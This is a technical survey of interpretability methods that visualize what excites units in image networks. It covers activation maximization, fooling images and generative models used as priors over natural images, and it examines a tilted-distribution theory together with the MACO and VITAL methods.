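# Generative models as priors over natural images in neural network interpretability

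## Why finding what excites a unit requires a prior over images

An image-recognition network uses millions of numbers, adjusted during training, to turn a picture's pixel values into an output such as a class label. Nobody specifies what the intermediate quantities represent. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards, and one of their oldest methods in vision is to pick a single component, find images that excite it strongly, and infer its role from what those images show. The idea comes from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations.

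With an artificial network, researchers can also compute from scratch an image that excites a unit. Without a constraint, the result tends to resemble television static. Researchers therefore constrain the image to stay close to what a photograph could show, and many now do this with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. But a viewer who sees a convincing bell pepper then cannot tell by looking how much of it comes from the network under study and how much from the generative model.

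### Units and activations

A *unit* is the component being interpreted, which may be a single neuron, a channel (one pattern detector applied at every position in the image) or an output class. Its *activation*, s(x), is the number the network computes for it on image x. For an output class, this number can be a raw value or a probability, because the network computes a raw value for each class and then converts these values into probabilities that sum to one. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, warns that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely. If raw values are used instead, an image optimized for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" too, as Nguyen and colleagues note.

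Single neurons often make poor units. One neuron in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and cars. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put such mixtures down to superposition, in which one neuron takes part in encoding several concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to pull the mixture apart. It rewrites the activations h of a whole layer as a weighted sum of learned directions,

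h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

while training keeps nearly all of the weights zᵢ at or near zero for any one image. Each direction dᵢ is a *sparse autoencoder feature*, and its weight zᵢ serves as its activation. These features arrive without labels, so somebody has to find out what each one responds to.

### Searching a collection of photographs

*Dataset search* runs a fixed collection of images through the network and keeps those that activate a unit most, commonly the top nine. Zhou and colleagues cite *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) for the approach, but *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) had already described it and listed objections. Its advantages are that the images are real and that a researcher can look at weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest.

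However, the collection is finite, and the space of possible images is so large that the collection will lack many informative ones. The top nine images may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) show that a "grocery store" unit fires for rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the shop's façade seen from the car park. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features in early layers often fire on only a handful of patches, sometimes a single one. A viewer learns almost nothing about such a feature from the whole photograph, so the study displays the patches instead.

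Co-occurrence is a harder problem. If a unit fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph doesn't show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch, and more photographs of birds on branches won't help. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a case in which generated images separated the two. Researchers synthesized images that led a captioning network to output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images contained branches or trees but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption still included a bird. A search through photographs with that caption would probably have found many birds.

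### Computing an image instead

*Activation maximization* treats the question as an optimization problem. In the 2009 version by Erhan and colleagues, the aim is the image

x* = arg max s(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where the condition fixes the image's overall magnitude. Training a network adjusts its weights and leaves the images alone; here the weights stay frozen and the image changes. The procedure starts from random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises it:

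x ← x + η · ∂s(x)/∂x

The step size η is a matter of trial and error. The loop ends when the activation stops rising or reaches a chosen level.

Early results were encouraging. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting points per unit, and most led to roughly the same prominent pattern, which a person could often interpret. But their images were tiny (28 by 28 pixels for handwritten digits, 12 by 12 for patches of natural scenes), and their networks had learned to model the images rather than classify them.

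For a classifier of full photographs, however, applying the plain update to the "bell pepper" output produces an image that the network labels "bell pepper" but that looks like fine-grained noise to a person. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the standard demonstration in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They took AlexNet, which had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs, started from the average photograph plus a little noise, and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in a chosen class reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting "fooling images" were unrecognizable.

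The same study also evolved images without gradients, by mutating them at random and keeping whichever image the network rated highest. Mutating pixel values independently worked badly, with a median confidence across classes of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes passed 99%. Mutating a formula that generates regular, repeating patterns worked much better, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. People could not name those images either, at least until someone told them the class.

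Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If every pixel value moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation rises, to first order, by ε · Σᵢ |∂s/∂xᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect, and nothing in the sum favours changes that form an edge or a surface. The network's architecture also adds texture. Many networks shrink the image grid from layer to layer by skipping or merging positions, and *Feature Visualization* reports that each such operation leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. According to the article, this is an important part of the cause, but the full cause is unknown.

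Nguyen and colleagues offered a further hypothesis in 2014. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, which only requires drawing boundaries between classes. The region on the "starfish" side of every boundary can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region gets a confident label even if it resembles no training image.

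In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized images to match a caption using CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a shared 512-dimensional space. Adjusting pixels directly produced noise. They then built the image as a sum of layers at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, and shifted it randomly and added pixel noise during the search. This produced recognizable scenes from the same kind of network without a generative model. Readable and unreadable images can match a caption about equally well by the network's measure, so the search method determines which kind it finds.

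### What a prior adds

The usual solution is to decide in advance which images count as plausible. We can treat photographs of the world as draws from an unknown probability distribution, the *natural image distribution*. A *prior*, p(x), is any model or rule that stands in for this distribution. Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that the unconstrained update also has an implicit prior, a uniform one in which every image is equally likely. Almost every image drawn from a uniform prior looks like static, which helps explain the noise.

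Priors vary in strength. A weak prior, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, only discourages noise. Dataset search is at the other extreme, since it allows only images in the dataset. Methods between these extremes have to trade plausibility against activation, for instance by reweighting the prior towards images with high activation (the *tilted distribution*).

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for using photographs rather than some other set of tidy images. The first is that people can interpret natural images, and an explanation is only useful if people can understand it. The second is that the network under study is itself a model of natural images. Training shaped its responses to photographs but left its responses to random noise largely to chance, so anyone who wants to know what a unit does in ordinary use has good reason to stay close to photographs.

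Even when the images are readable, high activation alone is a poor guide to which one is clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies gradient ascent to an encoding model, a network that predicts brain responses. Across repeated runs for a face-selective brain region, the image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response.

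The case against a prior starts from evidence that networks use patterns people cannot interpret. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that the tiny perturbations that change a classifier's prediction exploit brittle features that are predictive of the label in standard datasets. It shows that a classifier trained on these features alone can work on new images. As long as networks rely on such features, the paper concludes, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by deleting all but 5% of the pixels in small images, or all but 10% in larger photographs, while keeping a classifier confident. The remaining pixels are meaningless to people, yet new classifiers trained only on these reduced images still generalize to test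 images reduced in the same way.

Some fooling images carry traces of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Fooling images can also transfer between networks. In the 2014 experiments with photograph classifiers, a second network with the same architecture but different starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images bred to fool the first. Between two different architectures, the figure fell to around 20%, so much of what the search exploits is specific to one network.

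A natural-image prior suppresses only those of these hidden patterns that photographs never contain. Brittle features are present in photographs but too faint for people to notice, so a prior that imitates photographs well will reproduce them along with the visible content. A viewer who sees a dog in the generated image then attributes the unit's activation to the dog, when it came partly from a texture the viewer can't see.

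Training can change how much static appears in the optimized images. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compares standard networks with networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. Optimization without regularization produces hard-to-discern patterns for the standard networks but easily recognizable features for the robust ones. The static therefore reflects a real property of standard networks, and a strong prior that produced clean images for both kinds of network would hide the difference.

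*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) raises the objection more generally, arguing that regularization is already an interpretation because it expresses the unit in terms of a set of natural images before anyone has looked at the visualization. Zhou and colleagues, who favour a natural-image prior, concede that it may steer explanations towards naturalistic images and miss evidence that is important to the network. Erhan and colleagues had found a hint of this problem in 2009, when they drew samples from a deep belief network, an early generative model, while holding one unit on. The samples could look like training images, whereas activation maximization produced images more like parts of them. They suggested that the parts might be the more accurate account of the unit, because all the other units also influenced the samples.

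### Generative models that can supply the prior

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues saw that a model of p(x) could identify fooling images by their low probability, but no generative model of the time could handle photographs as varied as those AlexNet was trained on. Several families of generative model have since become candidates, and they differ in what they provide. A density model gives the probability density at any chosen image, and a sampler draws new images. A generator alone only turns codes into images, without indicating which codes are likely.

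A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. A generator makes images from random codes, and a discriminator tries to tell those images from photographs. Feeding random codes to the generator produces sample images, but a GAN doesn't give the probability density of an image. A search through the *latent space*, the space of codes, uses the generator only to turn codes into images, and can reach codes that random sampling would hardly ever produce.

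A variational autoencoder learns an encoder, which compresses an image into a range of likely codes, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. It can also sample new images, and its training objective is a lower bound on log p(x), so it gives an approximate density.

Normalizing flows give both an exact density and a sampler. A flow turns random noise z into an image x through invertible steps, so the image's log density is log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|. The drawback is that invertibility requires z to have as many dimensions as the image.

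A denoising autoencoder learns to restore corrupted images. For small Gaussian noise, its correction is proportional to the *score function*, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the image, even though the autoencoder provides neither a density nor a ready-made sampler. An optimizer can add this gradient to the gradient of the unit's activation to increase both the activation and log p(x). *Feature Visualization* distinguishes this approach from searching the latent space of a GAN or variational autoencoder.

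Diffusion models learn to remove noise at many levels, from faint grain to pure noise. They generate samples by starting from pure noise and denoising step by step, and they estimate the score function at every noise level. Computing a density from a diffusion model takes extra computation, and the methods that need less of it give only a bound.

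## Theory: an explanation as a reweighted distribution of images

Even with a prior over natural images, someone must decide how far the images used to explain a unit should depart from ordinary photographs in return for more activation. Zhou and colleagues proposed a rule for this in a May 2026 paper, accepted as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICML. They define the explanation of a unit as a probability distribution over images, q(x), and a researcher looks at images drawn from it.

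They ask two things of q. Its images should excite the unit, so their mean activation must reach a target m:

E_q[s(x)] ≥ m.

They call this faithfulness. The images should also stay close to the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)].

The KL divergence is how much more probable q makes an image than p does, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over images drawn from q. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if q and p are the same, and infinite if q gives any probability to images that p rules out. Zhou and colleagues call a small KL divergence "interpretability". They choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the prior among all those that reach the target.

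### Deriving the tilted distribution

The solution has to satisfy two conditions: its probabilities must sum to one, and its mean activation must equal m. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each condition (c and β) and sets the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero at every image x:

log q(x) − log p(x) + 1 + c − β·s(x) = 0.

Solving for q(x) and collecting the constants into one factor gives the tilted distribution:

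q_β(x) = p(x)·exp(β·s(x)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = E_p[exp(β·s(x))].

A zero derivative only produces a candidate. To show that it is the minimum, substitute q_β into the divergence from any other distribution q:

KL(q‖q_β) = KL(q‖p) − β·E_q[s(x)] + log Z(β).

The left side can't be negative, so every q that reaches the target has KL(q‖p) ≥ β·m − log Z(β). q_β attains this bound when its mean activation is m.

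The mean activation under q_β, where β is the guidance strength, equals the derivative of log Z(β). It rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of the activation, so a computer can find the right β by adjusting it up or down until the mean reaches m. If images from the prior already average m or more, β is zero and the solution is the prior.

In a toy example, each image is in colour and measures 256 by 256 pixels, giving 196,608 values, and the prior is N(0, I), so each value is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. This prior produces static, so it is a poor model of photographs, but every quantity has an exact formula. The unit's activation is s(x) = w·x, where w is a fixed pattern of length 1. Across images from the prior, this activation is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The target activation is 5.

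Completing the square gives

exp(−|x|²/2)·exp(β·w·x) = exp(β²/2)·exp(−|x − βw|²/2).

The tilted distribution is therefore the same Gaussian noise, now centred at βw, and Z(β) = exp(β²/2). Its mean activation is β, so a mean activation of 5 requires β = 5. The KL divergence is then 5β − log Z(β) = 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 nats.

This result holds in any number of dimensions, because the ratio q_β(x)/p(x) depends on the image only through its activation. If two images excite a unit equally, tilting leaves their relative probability unchanged. The unit determines which images share an activation level, tilting changes how often each level occurs, and the prior alone determines which images are typical within a level.

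The formula predates the KL argument for it. If s(x) is a classifier's log probability log p(y|x) for class y, and β = 1, then the tilted distribution is p(x|y) by Bayes's rule. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) used this product of an image model and a classifier to interpret earlier activation maximization methods. Zhou and colleagues apply the same form to units without labels and give a reason for choosing it over other reweightings.

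The framework also covers methods that add a second goal, such as agreement f(x) with a class label or a caption. The solution is then proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x) + η·f(x)), where η weights the second goal. Requiring more agreement than images from q_β already have always moves the distribution away from q_β. Two sets of images can then excite the unit equally and still look different because of f.

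### Requiring every image to pass a threshold

A stricter rule would demand that every image exceed a threshold t. For any distribution that obeys it,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_t) − log P(s(x) > t),

where p_t is the prior restricted to the images above the threshold and rescaled to sum to one, and P is probability under the prior. The last term is the same for every q, so the minimum is at q = p_t, the truncated prior. Sampling from it takes no optimization: draw images from the prior and throw away those below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues regard dataset search as a finite version of this procedure, with a collection of photographs as the draws.

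For a fair comparison, the truncated images in the toy case should also have a mean activation of 5. A standard normal variable restricted to values above a threshold t has mean φ(t)/(1 − Φ(t)), where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Setting this to 5 gives t ≈ 4.807. An image from the prior exceeds that level with probability 7.66 × 10⁻⁷, about once in 1.3 million draws, so the KL divergence is −log(7.66 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 14.1 nats. A collection as large as the one AlexNet learned from would contain one such image on average, and would have about a 37% chance of containing none. Reweighting the collection smoothly doesn't help much, since no reweighting can raise the mean above the highest activation in the collection. As β grows, nearly all the weight falls on the image with that activation.

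Zhou and colleagues claim that tilting has three advantages over truncation, one of which is that fewer images crowd just above the threshold. High activations are rare under the prior, so most images that pass a high threshold only just pass it. In the toy case, the truncated images exceed the threshold by 0.19 on average, and about 40% of them have activations between 4.81 and 4.91. About 7% of the tilted images above the same threshold fall in that band. In general, the fraction of passing images within a small distance δ of the threshold t is about δ·f_s(t)/P(s(x) > t), where f_s is the density of activations under the prior. Tilting lowers this fraction because it upweights activations far above the threshold more than those near it.

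However, the comparison leaves out the tilted images below the threshold, which make up 42% of the total in the toy case. Both sets have an average activation of 5, so the truncated images are "barely activated" only relative to the threshold, which is just below that average. The tilted images cover a wider range of activations, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.19. This is useful if the unit responds to different things at different levels, as one feature in their experiments did with tennis courts and tennis balls.

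Their argument about stability considers a small increase in the threshold. The old truncated distribution gives some probability to images between the two thresholds and the new one gives them none, so the KL divergence from old to new is infinite. A small change in β, by contrast, changes the tilted distribution by a small KL divergence. However, the KL divergence from the new truncated distribution to the old is finite and shrinks to zero as the change in threshold does.

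Total variation distance gives a fairer comparison. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it is the same in either direction. Raising the target mean from 5 to 5.1 moves the truncated distribution by 0.41 and the tilted distribution by 0.04. Zhou and colleagues prove that truncation is more sensitive than tilting when activations are normally distributed and the threshold is at or above the mean, and that its disadvantage grows as the threshold rises.

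This difference between the distributions is real, though a viewer might not notice it. The 41% of truncated images that drop out had activations between 4.81 and 4.91, and images with slightly higher activations replace them. An explanation changes visibly only if images at neighbouring activation levels look different.

The remaining advantage of the tilted distribution q_β is a smaller KL divergence to the prior at matched activation. This follows from its definition as the closest distribution to the prior that reaches the target. By the identity used in the derivation, the difference equals the KL divergence from the truncated distribution to the tilted one, which is 14.08 − 12.5 = 1.58 nats in the toy case. However, the two distributions differ along only one of 196,608 directions, and images from both would look like static to a person.

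### A test with four clusters

Zhou and colleagues checked the three claims on a prior with a known density: four equal Gaussian clusters in a plane, centred at (±2, ±2), each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The simulated unit responds only to direction,

s(x) = 4·[1 − cos(θ(x) − π/4)],

where θ(x) is the angle of the point x. The activation is 0 in the direction of the upper-right cluster, 4 towards the two clusters next to it and 8 towards the opposite one, so its mean under the prior is 4. They adjusted the threshold and β until truncation and tilting both gave a mean of 5, then 6, then 7.

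| Mean activation | Constraint | Fraction of passing points within 0.05 of the threshold | Total variation distance from the prior | Total variation distance moved when the mean rises by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Truncation | 0.0103 | 0.2030 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilting | 0.0101 | 0.1499 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Truncation | 0.0140 | 0.4183 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilting | 0.0104 | 0.3137 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Truncation | 0.0186 | 0.6198 | 0.0346 |
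| 7 | Tilting | 0.0083 | 0.5095 | 0.0187 |

Tilting has the lower value in all nine comparisons. The theorem guarantees only a smaller KL divergence from the prior, so the results for total variation distance are informative. The evidence for crowding is weaker. At a mean of 5 the difference is 0.0002, which could be sampling noise, since the published table gives no error estimates. Even at a mean of 7, fewer than 2% of the truncated points lie in the narrow band above the threshold. The test also uses only two dimensions and no generative model, so it confirms the mathematics in a simple case but does not show how large the effects are for images.

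### A regularizer also acts as a prior

Activation maximization usually returns one image instead of a distribution. Its common form subtracts a penalty R(x), the regularizer, from the activation:

x* = arg max [s(x) − λ·R(x)].

Taking the exponential doesn't move the maximum, so x* is also the mode, or densest point, of a distribution proportional to

exp(s(x) − λ·R(x)) = exp(−λ·R(x))·exp(s(x)).

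This is a tilted distribution with β = 1 and exp(−λ·R(x)) in place of p(x). A regularizer therefore acts as a prior even if nobody intended it to. This makes precise the complaint in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* that regularization is already an interpretation.

Such penalties are still in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes features from a sparse autoencoder by maximizing their activation minus two penalties, one on large pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. Together they favour muted, smooth images. A smooth patch in a generated image may be there because the feature responds to smoothness or because the penalty favours it. The method also applies random transformations to the image at every step, which adds preferences that don't appear in the formula for R.

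Reading a regularizer as a prior has a gap, though, because one optimized image is compatible with many distributions. Multiplying the whole objective by a positive constant widens or narrows the distribution but does not change the optimal image. For example, with the penalty R(x) = |x|² and λ = 0.1, the toy unit's optimal image is 5w, which is also the mode of its tilted distribution. But exp(w·x − 0.1·|x|²) describes a distribution with five times the variance of the tilted one.

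Nguyen, Clune and colleagues show what has to change for an optimizer to become a sampler. Their update is

x ← x + ε₁·∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂·∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards plausible images in general, and the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class. With suitable step sizes and enough noise, repeating the update produces approximate samples from the target distribution. Without the noise, the image climbs to a mode. Unconstrained activation maximization has neither the ε₁ term nor the noise. Shrinking the image a little at each step, a common form of regularization, adds a Gaussian prior but no noise.

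Zhou and colleagues also compared optimization with sampling in the four-cluster setting. The optimized points were much further from the prior than those from EnergyDPS, their diffusion-based sampler. This is weak evidence about optimization in general, because their penalty, R(x) = −x₂, rewards a high second coordinate and is unrelated to the four clusters. Using −log p(x) as the penalty would have separated the effect of seeking a mode from the effect of a mismatched prior.

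### Why the densest image can be unlike any sample

Even with the right prior, the mode of a distribution can be very different from its typical samples. In the toy case, the mode of the tilted distribution is 5w, which has norm 5. A sample is 5w plus noise in every dimension, and the noise has a norm of about √196,608 ≈ 443. Nearly all samples have norms between 441 and 446. A perfect optimizer would therefore return an image with a norm almost ninety times smaller than a typical sample's.

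The density at the mode is also about e^98,304 times the density at a typical sample. Samples almost never fall near the mode because density is probability per unit of volume, and in many dimensions there is hardly any volume near a single point. At distance r from the mode, the density falls as exp(−r²/2), while the area of the sphere at that distance grows as r^196,607. Their product peaks at r ≈ 443. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains the typical set as the region where neither density nor volume is negligible. The documentation for the statistical modelling program Stan describes it as the central band of log densities into which almost all draws fall. For a normal distribution in many dimensions, that band excludes the mode.

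Zhou and colleagues bound this effect. For a standard normal distribution in D dimensions, a sample lies within half the typical distance of the mode with probability at most exp(−9D/64). With 196,608 dimensions, this is e^−27,648, or about 10^−12,007. Running the optimizer many times doesn't produce typical samples, even with its small errors, because the results still gather around the mode. To resemble samples, they would have to lie about 443 units from the mode in correctly distributed random directions, and an optimizer that did this would in effect be a sampler.

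The same geometry affects a diffusion model's starting noise. StressDream's *The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* notes that training uses noise from the thin shell at radius √D. An optimizer that shrinks the starting noise towards zero raises the noise's probability density but gives the model an input unlike any in training.

An untypical image can still be a good explanation. In the toy case, the mode 5w is a better explanation than a typical sample because it shows the pattern that the unit detects without static. If w spreads evenly over the image, each pixel value in a tilted sample shifts by only 0.011 standard deviations, so a viewer who doesn't already know the pattern is very unlikely to see it. Reducing the norm of the static to that of the pattern would require averaging roughly 7,900 samples.

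*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) describes a similar case in text, a distribution over good 100-word stories in which each word is misspelled with probability 1/10. The most probable story has no errors, but a sample has ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives the probability of an error-free sample as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would be right if each word were misspelled with probability 9/10.) *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) concludes that an atypical mode can be harmful, harmless or helpful depending on the purpose. It adds that a perfectly trained model would have the same mode, so a strange mode is not evidence that a generative model is bad.

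The case for using samples is stronger when the prior is over photographs, because a viewer can interpret the detail in them. Samples also show how much the images that excite a unit vary, which a single optimized image can't.

### Whether closeness to the prior is interpretability

The proofs don't use any property of natural images, so they hold for any p, including the static in the toy case. There, the tilted distribution is by this definition the most interpretable explanation with a mean activation of 5, although nobody could interpret any image drawn from it. "Interpretability" here refers to a distance, and experiments with viewers are needed to test whether reducing that distance helps people understand a unit.

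Zhou and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish interpretability from realism and suggest that when people can't read the raw data, the prior should cover a related form that they can. In seismic imaging, for example, the prior could describe reconstructed maps of wave speed instead of the recorded waveforms. But choosing such a form means judging what people can understand, and the theory includes no guidance on that.

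Constraining only the mean activation works poorly for sparse features, which are inactive on most images. Suppose a feature has activation 10 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest, and the target mean is 5. The closest distribution with that mean has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats from the prior. Half of its images activate the feature, and the other half are unrelated to it. Truncation at any level between 0 and 10 keeps only images that activate the feature, and gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. A target of 9.9 would raise the share of activating images to 99%, but then the tilted and truncated distributions are nearly the same.

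Tilting also depends on the scale used to measure the activation. Replacing s(x) with its cube doesn't change the ranking of images, so truncation selects the same images if the threshold is cubed too. But the tilted distribution changes, because exp(β·s³) grows much faster than exp(β·s). The theory gives no reason to prefer one scale to another.

A good prior creates a more serious problem because it reproduces the correlations between the contents of photographs, whereas the values in the toy prior are independent. Suppose x₁ represents the presence of a bird and x₂ the presence of a branch, each with standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that the unit's activation equals x₁. Tilting to a mean activation of 5 raises the average of x₁ to 5 and the average of x₂ to 4, again with a KL divergence of 12.5 nats from the prior. Truncation gives the same two averages.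 The generated images would be full of branches even though branches don't affect the unit's activation.

In general, if the prior is a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, tilting shifts the average image in the direction Σw, while the unit computes w·x. Dataset search has the same co-occurrence problem, and a more accurate prior reproduces it more accurately. The tilted distribution correctly describes which natural images excite the unit. To find out which part of those images the unit responds to, a researcher has to change the bird and the branch separately, which produces images that are unlikely under the prior.

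## Priors before diffusion: hand-built image statistics and GAN generators

Before diffusion models, researchers built priors in two ways. Some wrote down simple properties of photographs and penalized images that lacked them. Others trained a network to generate images and searched only among the images it could produce. Most of this work dates from 2013 to 2023 and is no longer current, but newer methods reuse many of its parts.

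### Penalties and filters

The simplest hand-built priors describe pixels and their neighbours. A penalty on large pixel values assumes that extreme intensities are rare. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels i and j,

TV(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

and penalizing it assumes that photographs consist mostly of smooth regions. Along a single row of pixels, a sharp step from 0 to 1 costs 1, and so does a gradual ramp from 0 to 1. A speckle that rises to 1 and falls back costs 2. The penalty therefore acts against noise more than against edges. If the differences are squared, a ten-pixel ramp costs only 0.1 while the sharp step still costs 1, so this version blurs edges too.

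A researcher can also clean up the image directly at every step. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues writes this update as

x ← r(x) + η·∂s(x)/∂x,

where r can be any operation on the image, even one without a derivative. Blurring assumes that fine detail doesn't matter, so it removes real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter averages only pixels that are close in both position and colour, which preserves edges better. Jitter shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each update. It assumes that an object remains the same object after a small movement, and it works against patterns that excite the unit only at one exact alignment with the pixel grid.

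Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) points out that fine detail can then still appear if the gradient consistently favours it across steps.

Patch statistics replace these assumptions with data. One version penalizes the distance between each patch of the image and the most similar patch in a database of photographs, and another fits a probability model to real patches. Both can favour realistic colours and textures, which a smoothness penalty does not capture. However, individually realistic patches can still combine into an impossible image.

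All these priors are local, so they don't limit how many times part of an object appears in an image. An image optimized for "bell pepper" often contains pieces of pepper scattered across the frame, and one for "ostrich" may contain several heads and no body. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues explain that the gradient both intensifies the ostriches already in the image and adds fragments of new ones.

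They tried two fixes. One starts with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce a single blurry object, and then sharpens the centre of the image more than the edges. The other starts from an average of real photographs instead of random pixels. They grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters by the network's activations, then averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Starting from each average produced separate images of, for example, red and green peppers.

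Starting from an average photograph determines much of what the search produces, though. For some images optimized for "grocery store", the network's most confident label was "custard apple" or "fig". Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that rows of fruit are one facet of the class, and many of its training photographs do show produce. But they expect that an unregularized search would have made "grocery store" the top label. The fruit was already in the photographs averaged to make the starting image, and the penalties kept the search close to that image.

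### MACO fixes the Fourier magnitudes

Local penalties also stopped working as networks grew deeper. *Feature Visualization* had already switched from optimizing pixels to optimizing waves. The Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Optimizing these waves and amplifying the low frequencies, with the help of about a dozen random transformations, suppressed enough noise for the method to work on VGG, an older network.

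Fel and colleagues applied the same method to a vision transformer. They averaged the spectra of ten images for each of 1,000 classes and found far more energy at high frequencies than in photographs. They suspect that amplifying the low frequencies no longer works when a network is too deep.

Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimization), replaces the amplification with a hard constraint. It fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of photographs and searches over the phases φ alone:

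φ* = arg max E_τ[s(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))], where r = E|F(x)| over photographs.

Here τ is a random crop, covering about a quarter of the image on average, plus a little random noise. In the pseudocode by Fel and colleagues, the search begins with random phases. It adjusts half as many values as a search over the full spectrum and has no penalty weight to tune. The choice of phase is based on experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase rather than magnitude.

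Fel and colleagues avoid a generative model because, they argue, a learned prior makes it impossible to separate its own contribution from that of the network under study. They call methods without one faithful because these depend only on that network, which is too strong a claim, since r comes from photographs and every regularizer acts as a prior. MACO's prior is still weak, though, and we can work out exactly what it assumes. The magnitudes determine only how strongly pixel values correlate at each distance and direction, averaged over the image. Natural magnitudes combined with random phases produce a cloudy texture, which MACO allows as readily as a photograph of a shark.

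In another respect the constraint is too strict. A picture of gravel has more fine detail than a picture of fog, so hardly any photograph has exactly the average magnitudes. Fel and colleagues also concede that an image may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature.

In their tests, six other classifiers recognized between 48% and 84% of the MACO images made for a vision transformer, compared with 25% to 62% of images from the earlier Fourier method. For another transformer, removing the random crops and then the noise raised the average activation of the class output from 5.05 to 8.18 and then 11.7, but each removal made the images look less like photographs. So even with such a weak prior, the image a researcher sees depends on how much activation the method gives up for realism.

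### VITAL matches the activations of real photographs

MACO's images still tend to repeat the same pattern across the frame, because fixing the Fourier magnitudes doesn't limit the number of copies. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses this by matching activation distributions instead of maximizing activation. It takes reference photographs that excite the unit and searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of the photographs.

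For each channel, VITAL sorts the activations at all positions by size. It compares the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on:

L(x) = Σ_{l,c} mean_k [a_{l,c,k}(x) − ā_{l,c,k}]² + α₁·TV(x) + α₂·‖x‖.

Here a_{l,c,k}(x) is the k-th largest activation in channel c of layer l, and ā_{l,c,k} is its average over the reference photographs. The method minimizes L. Suppose a channel that detects pepper skin has four positions, and its sorted activations average 9, 1, 0 and 0 over the references. An image covered in pepper skin, with activations 9, 9, 9 and 9, has a mean squared difference of 56.5 from these averages. An image with activations 0, 9, 1 and 0 has a difference of zero, because sorting ignores position. VITAL therefore discourages repetition but doesn't directly constrain layout, and Görgün and colleagues report that it has difficulty with complex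 spatial arrangements.

If a unit detects an animal's ear, its reference photographs may all contain grass, and matching their activations would reproduce the grass. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit. The estimate comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the unit's activation backwards and divides it among the earlier activations that produced it. This weighting is meant to solve the co-occurrence problem that dataset search and the tilted distribution share, and it works only as far as the relevance estimates are right.

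Like Fel and colleagues, Görgün and colleagues avoid using a GAN or an autoencoder on the grounds that nobody can tell which parts of the image are due to it. VITAL's reference photographs raise a similar doubt. VITAL chooses new ones for each unit, whereas a prior over natural images is the same for every unit. For a class output, it picks random photographs of the class. If these show whole dogs and the network relies only on fur, an image that matches their activations may still show a whole dog.

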